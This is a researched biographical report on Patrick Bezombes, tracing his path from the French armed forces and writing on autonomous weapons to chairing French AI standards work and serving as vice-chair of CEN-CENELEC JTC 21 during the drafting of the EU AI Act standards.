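# Patrick Bezombes: his career from the French armed forces to European AI standardisation

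## Who is Patrick Bezombes, and what did he do before AI standards?

Patrick Bezombes is a French engineer and retired general officer who works on technical standards for artificial intelligence. He has chaired the French national committee on AI standards and been vice-chair of JTC 21, the European committee that writes standards to support the EU's AI Act. He says that before this he worked on sensors and the military use of AI.

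### Standards and the people who run them

A standard is a voluntary technical document that sets out requirements, definitions or methods, agreed by consensus within a recognised body. In France that body is AFNOR, whose committees bring together experts from companies, universities and government. A heading near the front of AFNOR's *Stratégie française de normalisation 2025-2030* (2026) describes standardisation as an instrument of power for French industry.

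AFNOR also represents France in the European bodies CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards organisations, and in the international bodies ISO and IEC. Each level has an AI committee: AFNOR's in France, JTC 21 under CEN and CENELEC, and SC 42 under ISO and IEC.

The European Commission can send the European standards bodies a standardisation request, a formal request to write harmonised standards for a particular law. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a harmonised standard, authorities presume that a product following it meets the legal requirements it covers, though companies may show compliance in another way. The AI Act relies on this arrangement for high-risk systems. *Définir un cadre de confiance pour l'IA* (Fauroux, 2025) accordingly presented voluntary standards as a way to build trust in AI alongside the regulation.

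A committee's chair runs its meetings and steers the members towards consensus, and the vice-chair assists and stands in for the chair. A convenor leads a working group, the smaller body where experts draft the text. None of the three can impose a standard, so a title alone is poor evidence of which parts a person wrote.

### Engineer and general officer

The main source for Bezombes's earlier career is a single slide about himself. It opened a short presentation he gave in October 2019 for StandICT, an EU-funded project that supported European experts in standards work. He listed degrees in automation and in perception systems and robotics, without naming a school or a year. A robot's perception systems turn signals from cameras, radar and other sensors into a picture of its surroundings.

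He then described himself as a retired general officer who had worked on procurement and technical policy for sensors, which fits his degrees. He said he had also written "the French military doctrine for the use of AI" and been "key in promoting" an ethics committee for the armed forces. He gave no dates and did not say which of this work he had done in uniform.

In France, "general officer" covers several grades and more than one corps, including admirals and the general engineers of the armaments corps. Searches turned up no rank, corps, posting or retirement date for Bezombes. The Journal officiel, the French state's gazette, publishes decrees on the appointment of generals and may well contain these details. As for dates, the slide shows only that he had left the forces by October 2019, when he was working as an AI consultant.

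### The 2018 article on military robots

A year before those slides, Bezombes published an article on autonomy and military robots in a special issue of the Cahiers de la Revue Défense Nationale, a series attached to a French defence journal. The 264-page issue, *Autonomie et létalité en robotique militaire* (2018), came from the Centre de recherche des écoles de Saint-Cyr Coëtquidan, part of the academy that trains French army officers. It grew out of two colloquia. The first, in December 2016, was about what people mean by remote operation and autonomy in military robotics. The second, in February 2018, was about building legal and ethical norms into robotic weapons at the design stage.

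Bezombes's article belongs to both discussions. In it, he distinguishes automation from autonomy and calls on the armed forces to clarify the legal, ethical and operational concepts under which they would use such machines. Its title also refers to "the Rule".

The distinction between autonomy and automation is important. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist who also contributed to the issue, examined it in detail in *La révolution de l'Intelligence artificielle (IA) en autonomie* (2018), though Bezombes may have drawn the line elsewhere. Ganascia explained that "autonomy" comes from the Greek for "self" and "law", so an autonomous thing, strictly speaking, gives itself its own laws. Engineers usually use the word in a weaker sense, for a machine that carries out a chain of steps with no person intervening, which Ganascia considers automation.

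Ganascia's example is a car told to drive to the swimming pool. An automatic car works out the route and goes there, while a strictly autonomous one might refuse because the parking is awkward. Similarly, an automatic weapon strikes whatever matches a radar signature that someone has specified in advance, while an autonomous one picks its own targets and does not obey orders. Ganascia argued that no responsible soldier would want the autonomous weapon.

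He then applied this to the usual definition of lethal autonomous weapons, as systems that select a target and fire without human intervention. Whether such weapons are new depends on what "select" means. A landmine already selects targets, without AI, in the sense of sorting what its sensors detect by a criterion fixed beforehand. A weapon that selected in the stronger sense, deciding for itself what should count as a target, would be new, but no one knew how to build one with the AI of the time. Ganascia concluded that fears of a revolution in warfare had little basis.

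The distinction between machines that pursue a goal someone gave them and machines that choose their own is useful however capable machines become. The reassurance that nobody knew how to build the second kind holds up less well, because it was a judgement about the technology of 2018. The two definitions also don't clearly cover a machine with a broad order and a long mission, which has to choose many smaller objectives along the way. In *Deus ex machina*, De Rochegonde (2022) treated autonomy more as a matter of degree, with advances in AI and robotics making weapons "more" autonomous after a long history of automation. She also found that disputes over the word were holding back the development and classification of these systems.

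Bezombes may have used "the Rule" to mean the rule that a machine either receives from people or makes for itself, which would fit the Greek root. He may instead have meant the law of war and the rules of engagement that bind whoever uses the machine. The two readings are close enough that he may have intended both, but nothing found settles the question.

His call for clearer concepts is easier to explain. On 12 September 2018 the European Parliament voted for a legally binding ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but France opposed a pre-emptive ban. A government that takes this position has to say which machines it would refuse to use and which it wants to keep, and its officers need to know who answers for a machine's actions. The argument is about what "autonomous" means. Hardly anyone disputes the meaning of "lethal", as Claude de Ganay observed in 2020 when he and another member of parliament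 presented their findings on the subject to the Assemblée nationale's defence committee.

The resolution they drafted for the Assemblée nationale used the term in its strict sense, for weapons able to set or change their own objectives mid-mission without human approval, under no supervision and outside any chain of command. By that definition, as the armed forces ministry held, such weapons did not yet exist. The European Parliament had used a broader definition, seeking to stop weapons whose critical functions, such as choosing and attacking targets, lack human control. A weapon that searches for a preset type of target and fires without human approval could fall under the European text but not the French one. The definition therefore decides much of the policy, and a military author has fair reason to want it settled first.

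France's official position rests on three principles from the armed forces ministry's AI strategy, *L'intelligence artificielle au service de la défense*. Weapons must respect international law. People must have enough control over them. Human commanders remain responsible, since they alone may set the rules by which a weapon operates. These principles address roughly the legal, ethical and operational questions that Bezombes wanted clarified. But many people inside and outside the ministry were working on them, and no document found links the wording to him.

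Bezombes continued to work on the subject in his next career. By October 2019 he was listing definitions of "autonomy" and "automation" among his contributions to SC 42.

### Did he write the AI doctrine?

The most likely candidate for the doctrine on Bezombes's slide is a joint (army, navy and air force) exploratory concept from July 2018. The date fits because it is more than a year before he made the claim.

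The label "doctrine" fits less well. In military usage, doctrine is settled guidance on how forces operate, while an exploratory concept is more provisional. A later example is the exploratory concept on a command-and-control architecture using AI that the CICDE (2022), the French armed forces' joint centre for concepts, doctrine and experimentation, issued in July 2022. It replaced a version only a year old, and the centre planned to complete it with lessons from a wargame that had not yet taken place. If Bezombes meant a text of this kind, "doctrine" overstated its status, though the word is understandable in a few lines of English for standards experts.

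The ministry's own AI strategy is a weaker candidate. It cites an official AI vocabulary that appeared in December 2018, so it is a later text than the July concept. The ministère des Armées also presents it as a roadmap for the whole ministry within the president's national AI strategy, which differs considerably from a doctrine of use for the forces.

No copy of the July 2018 concept turned up, so it is unclear whether it names Bezombes. Even a copy might not settle his role. The 2022 concept was issued under the name of General Étienne Patry, then director of the CICDE, and includes a table for amendments from readers of any rank. Documents produced this way tend to have a signatory and many contributors. If Bezombes was the main drafter in 2018, his name could easily be missing, so its absence would be only weak evidence against his claim. The claim is plausible but rests on his word,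 and "has written" may mean that he was the main drafter or one of several.

### The defence ethics committee

His other claim, about the committee, is easier to check, at least in part. The committee began work on 10 January 2020 under the chairmanship of Bernard Pêcheur, according to the Centre de recherche de l'Académie militaire de Saint-Cyr Coëtquidan. The date of the ministry's announcement was not found, but the plan was public by October 2019, when Bezombes told his audience that the committee "will deal with AI ethical issues".

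He was right about that. In April 2021 the Comité d'éthique de la défense gave its opinion on autonomy in lethal weapons, the subject of the special issue he had written for. Its starting questions included how the forces could keep their operational superiority without losing their values, what place to leave for people in war, and who is responsible for how war is conducted. Unlike Ganascia, the committee accepted in its *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie des systèmes d'armes létaux* that the idea of autonomous weapons marks a real technological and ethical break.

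The independent sources found for this report do not mention Bezombes in connection with the committee's creation. This is weak evidence against his claim to have promoted the idea, because an officer who argues for something inside a ministry usually does so in meetings and internal notes. His 2018 article shows that he was publicly pressing for ethical clarity before the committee existed, but it does not show that he was "key", a description that comes only from him.

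## How did he come to chair the French AI committee, and what did he do there?

Bezombes was chair of the French AI committee by 31 October 2019, the date of his StandICT slides. The search found no earlier document that gives him the title and no announcement of his appointment, so the start date and AFNOR's reasons for choosing him remain unknown. The slides list "numerous contributions" to SC 42 and a first version of a French draft standard, which suggests at least months of activity. His international work can't have gone back many years, because SC 42 first met in April 2018, in Beijing, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2020* (2020).

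By his account, his consulting work included "supporting the French administration in its handling of AI", though he did not say which ministry he was helping or on what terms. He also promoted standardisation, a national and European strategy for it, and the governance of ethics inside organisations. He worked on the same subjects as chair, so it is hard to separate the two roles.

### Why he needed StandICT's money

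Standards bodies don't usually pay the experts who write their documents. Employers normally cover the experts' time and travel, but independent consultants have to find the money elsewhere. StandICT fills this gap through open calls, in which experts apply for support and outside evaluators assess their proposals. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists more than 1,000 proposals and over 400 funded experts among the main outputs of a later round. The scheme now also supports organisations that host international standards meetings, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *StandICT Open Call 2*. That call had an April 2026 deadline and put particular emphasis on AI.

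Bezombes told the StandICT audience that support for AI standardisation was growing, but that people still thought the work was slow and uncertain and required a lot of money and staff. That made it hard to fund trips to international meetings, and he described travel and accommodation as a continuous struggle. He wrote that without StandICT, he "simply would not have done it".

This was a testimonial for a funder, so it is probably generous, and no record turned up of how much he received. But the problem he described was real. SC 42's first four plenaries took place in Beijing, Sunnyvale, Dublin and Tokyo, and its working groups met face to face in the same weeks, so anyone who wanted to argue over a draft in person had to travel. When the pandemic forced the committee to meet online, attendance rose from about 150 people to more than 220. *Virtual Plenary Meetings* (2020), by staff at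 ANSI, the American standards body that provides SC 42's secretariat, reported that online meetings had let in countries with no travel budget. A self-employed French expert probably faced the same obstacle.

### Head of the French delegation

Bezombes also led the French delegation to SC 42. Guidance that ANSI circulated for a different ISO committee gives an idea of the role. Only the head of each national delegation normally speaks in the plenary, unless the chair allows a colleague to speak. The position therefore carries some influence, but only as the representative of one country, and France was one of 31 full members of SC 42 in September 2020. Bezombes does not appear in the committee's list of officers and project editors from that month. The only French editor listed is Arnault Ioualalen, who was responsible for two documents on the robustness of neural networks. Bezombes could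 propose and argue for wording in the texts discussed below, but someone else edited them.

He was also organising a plenary in Versailles for April 2020, but SC 42 switched to virtual meetings a month before the planned week. It met online from 6 to 20 April, with a fortnight of working group calls between two plenary sessions of two hours each.

The committee came to Versailles four and a half years later, from 7 to 11 October 2024. AFNOR hosted the meeting and the French computer science institute Inria provided the premises. In ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024), the delegates thanked Bezombes and six others for helping to organise the meeting.

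### What became of his definitions

Bezombes said his definitions of autonomy and automation went to SC 42's working group on terminology, along with a "functional view of AI" and many editorial comments. The resulting standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology*, came out in July 2022. It defines autonomy and automation and has a chapter on the functions of an AI system.

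Under this standard, something is automated if it "under specified conditions, functions without human intervention". Autonomy is much more demanding, because an autonomous system must be "capable of modifying its intended domain of use or goal" without outside intervention, control or oversight. The standard also uses the term heteronomy for a system constrained by such outside control.

A driverless tractor can plough a field alone when a farmer tells it to, provided that the weather is dry and it stays inside a mapped boundary. It is automated because it works without a person under specified conditions. It is also heteronomous because the farmer can stop it or send it elsewhere. It may steer around a rock that nobody told it about, but this does not make it autonomous, since its goal is still to plough that field. To be autonomous, it would have to be able to give up ploughing and start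 hauling timber, or leave for another farm, without anyone being able to overrule it.

So most machines that people call autonomous are merely automated by this definition. The standard also describes an AI agent as an "automated" entity, and its section on cars is about "automated vehicles". "Autonomous" has a different meaning in EU law. *Autonomous systems*, by the Bavarian research institute bidt, quotes the EU's machinery rules, which define autonomous mobile machinery as having a mode in which all the essential safety functions work without an operator's permanent interaction. The tractor could easily meet that definition. bidt criticises the EU wording because a machine would stop being "autonomous" when a safety function failed, though it would be more natural to say that it had stopped being safe. But a manufacturer that has to use both documents still has to work with two meanings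 of "autonomous".

The wording on automation is not Bezombes's, since the entry cites a 2015 ISO/IEC vocabulary and changes "equipment" to "system", though he may have argued for borrowing it. The entry on autonomy cites no earlier source, so SC 42's own experts probably worded it, and he was one of those who had made proposals. Some French influence is plausible, because the entry also fits the strict sense of "autonomy" that French officials preferred for weapons and the distinction at the centre of his 2018 article. But many engineers and philosophers make the same distinction, the project editor was Wei Wei of Germany, and the foreword credits only the committee, so there is no basis for calling the definition his.

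### Oversight of AI

His other SC 42 work was in a group run jointly with SC 40, the committee on IT governance. He said he had contributed the "definition and concept of oversight" there, and that definitions of autonomous decision, automated decision, controllability and delegation were still in progress.

That group's standard, ISO/IEC's *Governance implications of the use of artificial intelligence by organizations*, appeared in April 2022. Because it is written for boards of directors and other governing bodies, "oversight" here means monitoring how an organisation carries out its policies and manages the related tasks, services and products, so that it can adapt when circumstances change. The term does not refer to an operator watching a system and standing ready to stop it.

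Oversight is one of only six terms that the standard defines for itself. None of the four that Bezombes described as unfinished is among them, although controllability has a subsection in the terminology standard. The idea of delegation survives in the body of the text. A board cannot delegate its accountability, and instructions that suit a human colleague may not suit a machine. The example is an order to "defer credit repayment until after the holidays", which a person would understand from context but an AI system could not carry out correctly because it is too imprecise. (Current language models would probably cope with that particular sentence, but the underlying worry about unstated assumptions remains.)

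Here too, the evidence does not show that Bezombes was the author. Peter Brown of the United Kingdom was the editor. A note to the definition of oversight refers to a governance standard from 2021, two years after Bezombes's slides, so others were still working on the entry after he described his contribution.

### The draft on the governance of ethics

Bezombes chaired a working group on the "Governance of Ethics for organisation" and said he was "editor and main contributor" of the first version of its French standard. He had also written a definition of "operationalised ethics", by which he presumably meant turning ethical principles into procedures that an organisation can follow. He expected France to propose the text as an international standard within about a month.

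No trace of that proposal turned up. In September 2020, nearly a year later, SC 42 had 21 active projects. One was an overview of ethical and societal concerns, but its editor was Viveka Bonde of Sweden, and the committee's list of possible new projects included nothing on ethics governance. The proposal would also have suited ISO's separate committee on the governance of organisations. WFEO (2022), the World Federation of Engineering Organizations, lists the projects under way there in August 2022. They included fraud control, internal investigations and conflicts of interest, but not this proposal.

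This evidence is not conclusive. France may have submitted the draft and lost the vote, or folded it into another project under a new title, but the draft probably never became an international standard in its own right. AFNOR was still running a workshop on ethics in organisations in January 2023, and participants in that series said they needed reference documents to apply. They would have had less reason to ask if the 2019 draft had become a well-known standard.

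### A national strategy for AI standards

In 2019 Bezombes listed a national AI standardisation strategy among his achievements, though he called it "still in progress and never ending". The strategy got money and a formal mandate two years later.

The mandate came from the Grand Défi on AI, which aimed to make AI systems secure, reliable and certifiable. It was one of several "grand challenges" through which the French government funds breakthrough technologies. The government's investment secretariat ran it in three parts, covering research, applications and standards. In May 2021 the state gave AFNOR the standards part, to create a "normative environment of trust" for certifying critical AI systems. The trade news site ActuIA put the state's contribution at €1.2 million. AFNOR consulted 260 French participants from the sector in the summer of 2021.

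The resulting roadmap had six priorities:

1. Standards on trust, covering security, safety, explainability, robustness, transparency and fairness. Each was to get a definition, technical requirements and ways of measuring it.
2. Standards on governance and management, with an emphasis on managing risk.
3. Standards on oversight and reporting, so that people can take over at critical moments and serious incidents come to light quickly.
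4. Standards on the skills of the bodies that certify AI systems.
5. Standards for certain digital tools, especially simulations that use synthetic data to train and test AI systems.
6. Easier access to standards and help with using them, including a consultation platform.

The third priority is close to Bezombes's own interests, and here oversight does include a person taking control of a machine. The governance of ethics, which he had pushed for in 2019, did not get its own heading. AFNOR built the programme from a consultation, so it would be wrong to treat it as the chair's personal plan.

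The roadmap probably came out in early 2022, most likely in the spring, though sources disagree. AFNOR's own slides, presented by its regional delegate Fauroux, date the mandate to May 2021 and the consultation that shaped the programme to that summer. ActuIA described the roadmap as recent in an article dated 25 April 2022 by *Patrick Bezombes*, ActuIA's index of its coverage of him. Hub France IA's *Plateforme de normalisation de l'IA*, a report by an association of French AI companies on its joint project with AFNOR, gives March 2021. That date can't be right because it precedes the mandate, and it may be a year too early.

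AFNOR did present a different text in March 2021, on "digital territoriality", which the French AI committee had produced with its cybersecurity counterpart. ActuIA's index also links Bezombes to this text but doesn't specify his role. AFNOR called it an "exploratory concept", the label the French armed forces use for their provisional thinking. Bezombes, a former general officer, may have brought the format with him, but this is only a guess.

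When the roadmap came out, Bezombes told ActuIA that contributing was "not reserved for large groups, quite the contrary". He argued that start-ups and smaller firms had to make their views heard because the choices made in standards would affect their core business. ActuIA reported that many French companies, especially start-ups, did not see why standards mattered, even though they were worried about complying with regulation.

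### The workshops, and the cost of standards

AFNOR had already begun looking for help with this. In December 2021 it announced a partnership with the investment secretariat and France Digitale, a start-up association. ActuIA's *Les PME technologiques et les start-ups bientôt actrices de la réglementation* included a warning not to underestimate the burden on the smallest companies.

AFNOR and Hub France IA then ran a series of online sessions, with France Digitale's support. Two introductory sessions in June and July 2022 drew 73 and 39 people. Nine more followed between October 2022 and April 2023, on subjects such as risk, ethics, compliance and the environmental impact of AI. Total attendance at these nine was 251, though the same person could be counted more than once, and the smallest session had ten people. Participants could comment anonymously on a shared online board, which may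 have encouraged them to be frank. Hub France IA's report does not mention Bezombes, who by then was also vice-chair of JTC 21.

The organisers judged that participating companies that used AI systems knew too little about the coming regulation and nothing about standards. Suppliers of AI systems knew more and were more alarmed. They feared that they would in practice need standards to show that they complied with the AI Act. They also objected to paying both to buy the standards and to implement them, which they said small firms could hardly afford. Participants also complained that it was difficult to work out which standards applied to them and to understand the text.

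These views come from people who chose to attend, so they don't show how common the complaint was among French AI companies. The objection is still serious, because if standards are the practical route to compliance, a firm that can't afford to use them is at a disadvantage even though the law officially leaves them voluntary.

AFNOR's answer addressed only part of it. The joint report recommended trust criteria with measures and requirements that start-ups and smaller firms could apply, a guide matching each AI system to the relevant standards, and tools for assessing risk. These would make standards less work to apply, but the report contains no reply from AFNOR about the price of the documents and no recommendation on it.

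The terminology standard that Bezombes contributed to is free, while ISO/IEC's governance standard costs €172 before tax from one online shop. Ten documents at that price would come to €1,720, which even a small company could probably afford. The staff time needed to read them, change how its engineers work and keep the records would cost far more. The recommendations were aimed at this larger expense.

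## Which European posts has he held, and what are his roles now?

Bezombes helped lead the AI Focus Group, the temporary group that planned Europe's work on AI standards. He then became vice-chair of its successor, the committee JTC 21, and led that committee's Working Group 1. The latest dated document found for the two JTC 21 posts is from May 2024, so it is unclear whether he still holds them.

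The evidence is mostly conference slides. Some are Bezombes's own, including *AI and Cybersecurity* (2021) and *European standardization in support of the European Artificial Intelligence regulation* (2022). Others come from colleagues: CEN-CENELEC's *Status of JTC 21 Activities in Response of the Standardization Request* (2024), and Hilding and Fischer's *European AI standardization and the AI Act* (2024), from the Danish standards body that provides JTC 21's secretary.

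| Post | Date documented | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Co-convenor of the AI Focus Group | October 2019 | His slides for StandICT |
| Co-chair of the AI Focus Group | 8 February 2021 | Bezombes, slides for a cybersecurity conference |
| Vice-chair of JTC 21 | 20 October 2022 | Bezombes, slides for a workplace safety network |
| Vice-chair of JTC 21 | May 2023 | His slides for a talk on the standardisation request |
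| Vice-chair of JTC 21 and convenor of Working Group 1 | 5 February 2024 | CEN-CENELEC, slides for a conference on AI |
| Vice-chair of JTC 21, and listed as a leader of Working Group 1 | 2 May 2024 | Hilding and Fischer, slides |

"Co-convenor" and "co-chair" probably describe the same job. The dates show when he held each post, but I found no announcement of an appointment or departure.

### From the AI Focus Group to JTC 21

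CEN and CENELEC launched the AI Focus Group in 2019, and it delivered its roadmap in September 2020. Five months later Bezombes told a conference that the group was turning into a joint technical committee on "AI and data", which could write standards rather than just recommend them.

He expected the new committee to endorse most of SC 42's international standards and build on them, with possible European projects on safety, ethics and sovereignty. The committee would also compare international standards with EU policy and talk regularly to the Commission. His slides do not show which of these ideas the roadmap recommended and which came from later plans.

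Bezombes dated the creation of JTC 21 to May 2021, while the European Commission gave June 2021 in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. Sebastian Hallensleben of Germany became the committee's chair.

### What Working Group 1 does

Working Group 1 is the Strategic Advisory Group, and most of its work is coordination. StandICT.eu's *CEN/CENELEC JTC 21 Artificial Intelligence WG1 Strategic Advisory Group* gives the group's official scope as helping JTC 21 find ways for European standards to support a trustworthy digital single market. The other working groups draft most of the technical requirements.

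Later documents give a clearer idea of what this means. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), published by the European trade union confederation, described three pieces of work in the group in December 2025:

- A technical report explaining how the planned AI Act standards fit together. Companies could use it to prepare while the standards themselves were late.
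- A "technical coherence forum", which looks for gaps, overlaps and inconsistent terms across the drafts.
- A task group on inclusiveness, which had surveyed JTC 21's participants and proposed ways to widen participation.

The convenor of such a group can influence how the standards fit together without drafting any of the requirements. Bezombes may have had some of that influence, but the documents do not show how he used it. A representative of ETUC has chaired the inclusiveness task group since it began in January 2023. The task group started in Working Group 2 and later moved to Working Group 1.

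### What he told audiences in 2021 and 2022

In February 2021 he spoke at a cybersecurity conference, and much of his talk was about certification. He was worried about AI systems that operate in open environments, where engineers cannot list every situation in advance. He said simulation could help to design, validate and certify these systems, and to investigate accidents. But a simulation needs a "digital twin" of the AI system and a model of its surroundings, and he asked whether these would need certifying too.

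If a simulated road never has ice on it, a self-driving car can pass every test and still be dangerous in winter. Certifying the simulation would help only if someone could show that it covers the conditions that matter, which is much the same difficulty as before.

Bezombes also called for work on "digital sovereignty", with possible standards on digital identity, ownership, jurisdiction and territory. AFNOR presented its text on "digital territoriality" the following month, so he was probably bringing a French idea to a European audience. However, he wanted Europe to handle the subject jointly "to avoid national bias".

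In October 2022, while the AI Act was still in draft, he spoke to EUROSHNET, a network of workplace safety specialists. He mainly discussed how horizontal standards, which apply to AI in every sector, relate to vertical ones, which apply to a single sector such as health or aviation. He used explainability as his example. The concept can be the same everywhere, but how much explanation a system must give depends on where people use it. A doctor deciding on treatment may need far more explanation than someone choosing a film.

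This division of labour is sensible, but it depends on the sectors accepting shared terms. For cars alone, Bezombes listed work by the engineering association SAE, two ISO committees, the United Nations and others. He found that standards were multiplying but their terms and concepts were not aligned at all.

He also wanted consumer associations, trade unions and small firms to take part. Three months later JTC 21 set up its inclusiveness task group, but the European Commission credits the group's creation to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) and Small Business Standards, which represents small firms.

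### The May 2023 talk

In May 2023, Bezombes gave a talk on the Commission's standardisation request, which was issued that month. He probably gave it at a conference of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA's *Agenda & presentation slides* lists him as vice-chair of JTC 21, from AFNOR, on a panel with Spanish, Dutch and German officials.

The request had ten subjects:

1. Risk management
2. Governance and quality of datasets
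3. Record keeping through built-in logs
4. Transparency and information for users
5. Human oversight
6. Accuracy
7. Robustness
8. Cybersecurity
9. Quality management by the companies that provide AI systems
10. Conformity assessment, meaning how to check that a system meets the requirements

For each subject, JTC 21 could adopt an SC 42 standard, develop one jointly with SC 42, or write a European one. Adoption saves time and lets a company follow the same text inside and outside Europe. In 2023, JTC 21 adopted the SC 42 terminology standard, to which Bezombes had contributed definitions, as a European standard. Logging was a joint project, while JTC 21 planned its own texts on risk management and trustworthiness.

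The weakness of adopting SC 42's standards is that SC 42 does not write them for the AI Act. In 2022 Bezombes said that JTC 21 should use international standards as much as possible, provided that they met European requirements. He had listed ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management systems, among the candidates for harmonisation, but the European Commission later found it unsuitable for the AI Act's requirement on quality management. "Risk" has different meanings in the standard and the law, and their management systems have different aims.

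If a bank's AI system wrongly turns down loan applicants, a management standard can treat this largely as a risk to the bank's objectives, such as keeping customers and avoiding fines. The AI Act addresses harm to the applicants, who could be left worse off even if the bank managed its own risk well. JTC 21 therefore wrote a separate European standard on quality management. In 2021, Bezombes expected SC 42's work to supply most of the foundation. He was right about terminology but too optimistic about some of the central legal requirements.

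In the May 2023 talk he named three difficulties. The first was overlapping laws and technologies. For example, an AI system in a medical device has to satisfy both the AI Act and the rules on medical devices. The second was conformity assessment. He had already warned in 2022 that the bodies testing and certifying AI would need the right skills.

The third was overlap among the requirements. An attacker who tampers with training data, for example, creates problems of cybersecurity, data quality and robustness. If three teams write rules for it separately, a company may end up with three different tests for the same weakness.

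Bezombes presented task groups as a response, some already formed and others under consideration. The later technical coherence forum does the kind of work needed to address the third difficulty, though it may not have been one of the groups he had in mind. By February 2024, JTC 21 also had a fifth working group, on cybersecurity.

### The standards arrived late

The delivery date for the harmonised standards moved several times. In October 2022 Bezombes showed a provisional timeline that ran to 31 October 2024. In May 2023 he gave the date as spring 2025. A year later, Hilding and Fischer still gave early 2025, although CEN-CENELEC had by then scheduled publication of the main European-written standards for 2026.

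The spring 2025 date was ambitious from the start because it allowed two years from the request, and CEN-CENELEC said standards usually take three to five. On the usual schedule, the standards would have appeared between mid-2026 and mid-2028.

In February 2025 the Commission reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their structure, scope and level of detail in the technical requirements. According to ETUC, the Commission later blamed much of the delay on a shortage of technical expertise. In late 2025 the group on risk management was also working through more than 400 requests to reconsider points in its draft. None of these sources connects the delays to Bezombes.

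In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC intervened to speed up the work. Their plan, set out in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, was to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then give final comments before a public enquiry, in which national members and others can respond. If the enquiry went well, the boards would skip the formal vote that normally follows.

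This saves time, but when the vote is skipped, JTC 21 deals with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard, so the first edition could come out with faults that people have already pointed out. Companies would then have to base their compliance work on that edition and perhaps change the work soon afterwards. With the law's deadlines approaching, an imperfect standard was probably still better for most companies than none.

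The latest status found is from July 2026, when *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, listed the European standard on quality management as published. A standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists had also been published, but it is not one of the ten subjects. The texts on risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity and conformity assessment were still drafts.

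After publication, each standard must also be cited in the Official Journal. As of February 2026, no standards for the AI Act had yet been cited there.

As first adopted, the AI Act applied most of its rules for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. Delivery of the standards in spring 2025 would have given companies more than a year to prepare, but they had one of the main standards only a few weeks before the August date. The Commission had anticipated this delay, and in November 2025 it proposed applying the high-risk rules only once standards and other support were available. The European Parliament and the Council still had to approve the change, and the search did not find which dates they finally adopted.

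### The Ombudsman's request for more transparency

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 about JTC 21's standard-setting process. It wanted experts' affiliations and meeting minutes made public, and consultants to declare their clients. It also argued that large technology companies had too much influence in the committee.

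The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the standards meaningfully before approving them (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). But she encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open and suggested ways to do so. Her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

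The European Commission and the standards bodies set out their positions in February, before this request, and no reply to the request itself was found. The Commission said it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. CEN and CENELEC's online platform names only the national body that appointed each expert. The Commission also argued that the public interest that requires access to finished harmonised standards does not extend to drafts and minutes, because they have no legal effect, and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially.

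The law is less settled than that suggests. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* noted in April 2026 that the EU's Court of Justice had ruled on finished standards but had taken no position on documents from the drafting process. There is also a practical argument for openness, because by the time a standard is final, its authors have already made the choices an outsider might want to question.

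The complainant had proposed rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that such rules would exclude companies that make AI systems and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. This is a strong reason not to ban conflicts of interest, but it hardly applies to publishing members' affiliations, which would exclude nobody.

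On the balance of interests, the Commission cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The figure is a count of people, so it is weak evidence of who drafts the most text. "Independents" may include consultants with corporate clients, which was part of the complaint.

In an annex to the Commission's reply, CEN and CENELEC said that their rules restrict working documents to participating bodies, but that anyone can comment during the public enquiry. They said they had done more than usual to inform people about AI standards, through a website, a LinkedIn group and the inclusiveness newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers. These channels help outsiders follow the drafts, but do not provide the requested minutes and affiliations.

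### His roles now

The same confidentiality makes Bezombes's current position hard to establish, because a change of officers would probably appear in JTC 21's minutes. Hallensleben (2025), in *Harmonised standards for the AI Act in the European and OECD context*, still described himself as JTC 21's chair on 8 May 2025. Searches found no document from 2025 or 2026 that names JTC 21's vice-chair or the convenor of Working Group 1.

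An undated StandICT.eu page lists Bezombes as convenor of the working group. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* page about the draft cybersecurity standard also lists him as a convenor. That page is undated too and lists at least one other convenor, so it may only repeat posts that people held elsewhere in JTC 21.

The latest firm evidence that he chaired the French AI committee dates from October 2019. He was still promoting AFNOR's AI roadmap in spring 2022, presumably as chair, but no recent document names the current chair.

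In May 2024, the latest date for which his posts are documented, Bezombes was vice-chair of JTC 21 and a leader of its Working Group 1. He may well have kept some or all of his posts since then. The last dated record of him in AI standards is from October 2024, when SC 42 thanked him for helping to organise its Versailles meeting.
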